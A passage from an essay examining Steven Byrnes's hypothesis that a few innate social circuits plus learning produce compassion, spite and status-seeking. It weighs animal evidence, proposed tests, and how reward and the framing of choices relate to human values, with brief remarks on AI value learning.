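If this is right, humans need fewer innate drives than the variety of their social motives suggests. A fragment theorist might list compassion, spite and the pursuit of status as three evolved drives, whereas Byrnes attributes all three to one circuit combined with learning. He admits that selection could just as well have produced two, three or seven circuits. He also expects separate circuits for play, love, lust, loneliness and the wish to be feared.

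Sympathy doesn't always lead people to help. If Tom's misery is unpleasant for Anna, she can relieve the feeling by cheering him up, but she can also walk on and think about something else, or persuade herself that he is fine or that he is a nuisance who deserves it. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend than that they look away. Part of his answer is that they enjoy imagining how kind they look to others.

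He is least confident about these circuits, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, the neurons for friend and enemy are "not yet known to science". He used to think people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from anyone with whom interactions feel important, such as a boss they only mildly like.

### Evidence from mice, songbirds and rats

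The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in *Asterisk*, describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" but thinks several findings support it. One, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Fei Chen and colleagues, is that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. Marblestone reasons that an area that learns needs little more than a rough scaffold and a learning rule, while an area that teaches has to contain a lot of information about the animal's way of life.

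This is reasonable evidence for the division between a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, but we can learn little from it about social drives. The same areas help control breathing, temperature and sleep, which might also need many kinds of cell. We can't tell from a catalogue of cell types which ones, if any, are involved in responding to friends and enemies.

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help to make isolation unpleasant, drive the mouse to look for company and increase its contact with other mice when they meet again. The need for company therefore seems to work somewhat like hunger, building up when the animal goes without. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found different hypothalamic neurons that combine signals about a mouse's internal state and social contact to control mating.

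These results show that the hypothalamus contributes to particular social drives, at least in mice. But a mouse could miss its companions without registering how any of them feel. Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit, so Dulac's results support his general approach more than his explanation of compassion.

Songbirds provide evidence about a different part of the hypothesis, that rewards can respond to learned information. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the memorised song or moves further from it, so its brain produces a reward signal by comparing a sound with a learned one. Byrnes's theory depends on such rewards, while Pope and Turner's picture of a few crude reward circuits is hard to reconcile with them.

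The error signals are strong when the bird practises alone, but the same circuits suppress them when it sings to a mate. Here a social situation turns down a learning signal, somewhat as Byrnes supposes happens when Anna attends to Tom. The resemblance makes his proposal more plausible, but it doesn't show that human brains learn about feelings this way, because singing is a specialised skill and the bird is judging its own notes rather than another bird's mood.

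Byrnes also mentions experiments in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only rats they felt friendly towards. These experiments come closest to the behaviour he wants to explain, but he concedes that they have a simpler explanation. A happy rat may squeak in a certain way, and other rats may innately like the squeak.

### What would test the hypothesis?

A reader of *Social drives 1* proposed several psychological experiments, including one that would record people's facial muscles while they thought alternately about a rival's strengths and faults. Byrnes doubted that such experiments were worth the time, because he could explain the results either way. For example, if people with more stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more often, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they looked less often, he could say that they were avoiding something they found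 overwhelming.

This is candid, but it means such results can't support the hypothesis either. The same problem affects Byrnes's explanation of why some people are kind but indifferent to status, and others the reverse. If one circuit produces both motives, we might expect them to be strong or weak together. He answers that the balance depends on when a person's circuit tends to respond. Someone who barely reacts to a voice in the distance, but does react to eye contact, will learn to care more about being liked than about other people's happiness.

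He predicts from this that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. Questionnaires could test this, but he hasn't checked, and he doesn't regard it as a strong prediction because many other things could affect the result.

Better tests would involve neurons. Byrnes suggests finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, tracing its connections, and studying each target as a possible source of the social attention reflex. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help, and he thinks researchers could produce one within years, but they would still have to find out what the circuits do.

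If researchers found good candidates in rats, they could switch them on and off. Silencing the reflex should make a rat less willing to free a trapped friend, even if it could still hear the friend squeak. Activating the neurons for "enemy" should turn the rat against that friend. The most important test would check whether cells that have learned to predict the rat's own distress also respond to its friend's distress, but only while the reflex is active. If a separate set of cells responded to the friend's distress from birth, Byrnes's central idea would be wrong for rats.

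Success in rats wouldn't settle whether the hypothesis holds in people. Researchers can rarely record from small groups of cells deep in a healthy person's brain, let alone switch them off. Tests in people may therefore have to rely on finding matching cells in human brains and on indirect evidence, such as whether people's arousal jumps when someone looks at them.

### The same drives in different lives

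Even a complete and correct list of innate drives wouldn't show what any adult values. Two women with identical drives might both like reading in bed and walking alone. One lives among people who admire the well-read and think solitary walkers are odd, while the other lives among people who admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing.

Suppose reading and walking each give both women a reward of 0.4, and approval adds 0.5 to whichever activity a woman's own friends admire. After enough evenings, the woman whose friends admire reading will estimate its reward at close to 0.9 and that of walking at close to 0.4, and the woman whose friends admire walking will estimate the reverse. Their drives are still identical, and a list of those drives would include the pleasure of approval but not what their friends approve of.

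*Social drives 2*, the source of the example, suggests that the two women differ in how they see themselves as well as in how they spend their evenings. When the first woman stays in with a book, she feels that she is being herself. The second sees the same evening as a lapse, and might use willpower or even therapy to become more of a walker. Byrnes explains this by the close connection between thinking about oneself and imagining how one looks to others. He wouldn't be surprised if some people turned their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, each time for a tiny bit of imagined approval.

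This matters for procedures like *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which rely partly on who people wish to be. If Byrnes is right, that wish depends heavily on whom they happen to admire, so the two women may wish to be quite different kinds of people despite their identical drives.

People can come to value almost anything, including honesty, ruthlessness or baggy jeans, if it wins approval from those whose opinions matter to them. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore, or deliberately offend, the taste of 40-year-olds.

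Researchers disagree about how much inborn machinery norms require. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes says the prevailing theory is that people inherit mechanisms specialised for dealing with rules, and she proposes an alternative based on cultural evolution. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval pass norms on by acting as reinforcement and punishment. Byrnes's hypothesis fits this argument well and adds an inborn reason why approval is rewarding.

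One reader objected that a wish for approval can explain why people keep punishing rule-breakers, but not how the practice began. Byrnes replied that people get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and others learn to read that anger as a sign of what the angry person cares about. Getting angry with liars then becomes a way to impress someone who admires honesty. This answer is incomplete because he hasn't worked out in detail how being a nuisance turns a friend into an enemy.

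A list of drives would still be useful for reverse-engineering values, because it would help an observer choose between explanations of someone's behaviour and might help predict how that person's values would have developed in another setting. Byrnes hopes to use such drives in AI systems that learn as brains do, so that those systems come to care about people. He has considered permanently setting the friend-or-enemy signal to "friend", which would remove spite. But the proposed circuit uses one's own feelings to interpret other people's, so a system that had never felt spite might misread people who do.

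Copying one drive without the others would also be risky. Sympathy alone would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy man's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks people mostly refrain because the approval drive discourages it. The value they hold in such cases, perhaps respect for the man's choice, isn't itself on the list of drives.

### Reward as evidence about values

AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in 2024 that reward is evidence about our values. On this view, someone can be unsure what she values and learn about it from what she finds rewarding, much as she learns about the weather by looking out of the window.

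To illustrate, suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that she values nursing. She spends a day on a hospital ward and enjoys it. If she values nursing, she had an 80% chance of enjoying the day. If she doesn't, she still had a 40% chance, because the staff are good company. Her estimate should rise to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

Now suppose she had taken a drug that makes any day enjoyable. She would have enjoyed the ward whether or not she valued nursing, so her estimate should stay at 50%. The rule for updating reward estimates doesn't account for why she enjoyed the day, so it would raise her estimate of how rewarding the ward is with or without the drug. People do sometimes account for the cause, for instance when they decide that they only enjoyed a party because of the wine.

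If reward is evidence, a list of innate drives would help us interpret it by showing what each drive responds to and when it is misleading, as when a sweetener produces the pleasure that evolved for sugar. The student could use the list to decide how far to trust her enjoyment, but it wouldn't be enough for her to decide whether to become a nurse.

The evidence view explains how people can be wrong about their own values more easily than shard theory does. In shard theory, the enjoyable day helps create the student's interest in nursing, so there may have been nothing for her to discover that morning. The difficulty with the evidence view is specifying what the evidence is about. Her values might be whatever she would conclude after enough experience, but then they may depend on which experiences she has and in what order. If they already exist in her brain, an investigator needs some way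 to recognise them.

The two ideas can be combined. A day on the ward might strengthen the student's interest in nursing and also help her understand how she already felt about looking after people. An investigator who treated the day only as evidence would miss that it had changed her, and so might wrongly conclude that she had always wanted to be a nurse.

### Values in how people divide up possibilities

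A complete record of someone's drives and rewards could still leave out part of what she values. Before people can compare options, they have to divide the future into options, and they can divide it in many ways. Someone planning an evening might choose between staying in and going out, or between seeing friends and being alone. The table gives invented average rewards for four kinds of evening.

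| | With friends | Alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Out | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.25 | |

If she has had equally many evenings of each kind and thinks in terms of place, staying at home looks better, and she may well end up alone. If she thinks in terms of company, she will ring a friend. Her drives and past rewards are the same in both cases, but her choices differ because she frames the decision differently.

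Some philosophers therefore count these divisions as part of what a person values. A man who grew up poor and is now rich may sincerely believe that saving money no longer matters to him, and feel no pride when he does it. Yet in a shop he still sorts the food into discounted and full-price before he thinks about what he would like to eat. He wouldn't list thrift among his values if asked, but it still affects what he buys.

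In his case, this may be just an old habit that he would drop if someone pointed it out. But nobody can consider every possible evening or every item in a shop separately, so people always need some way of grouping them. A mother who automatically divides her plans into those that include her children and those that don't is doing what we would normally expect of someone who values her children. The argument applies only to limited minds like ours, because a mind without limits could evaluate each possibility by itself.

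Innate drives may influence how people group their options. If Byrnes is right about the social attention reflex, it keeps drawing attention to other people, which would make "Who will be there?" a natural question. But genes can't determine whether a shopper asks about price, calories or the treatment of animals, because people have to learn those ideas. To specify a person's values, an investigator would also need to know which questions she asks before she chooses.
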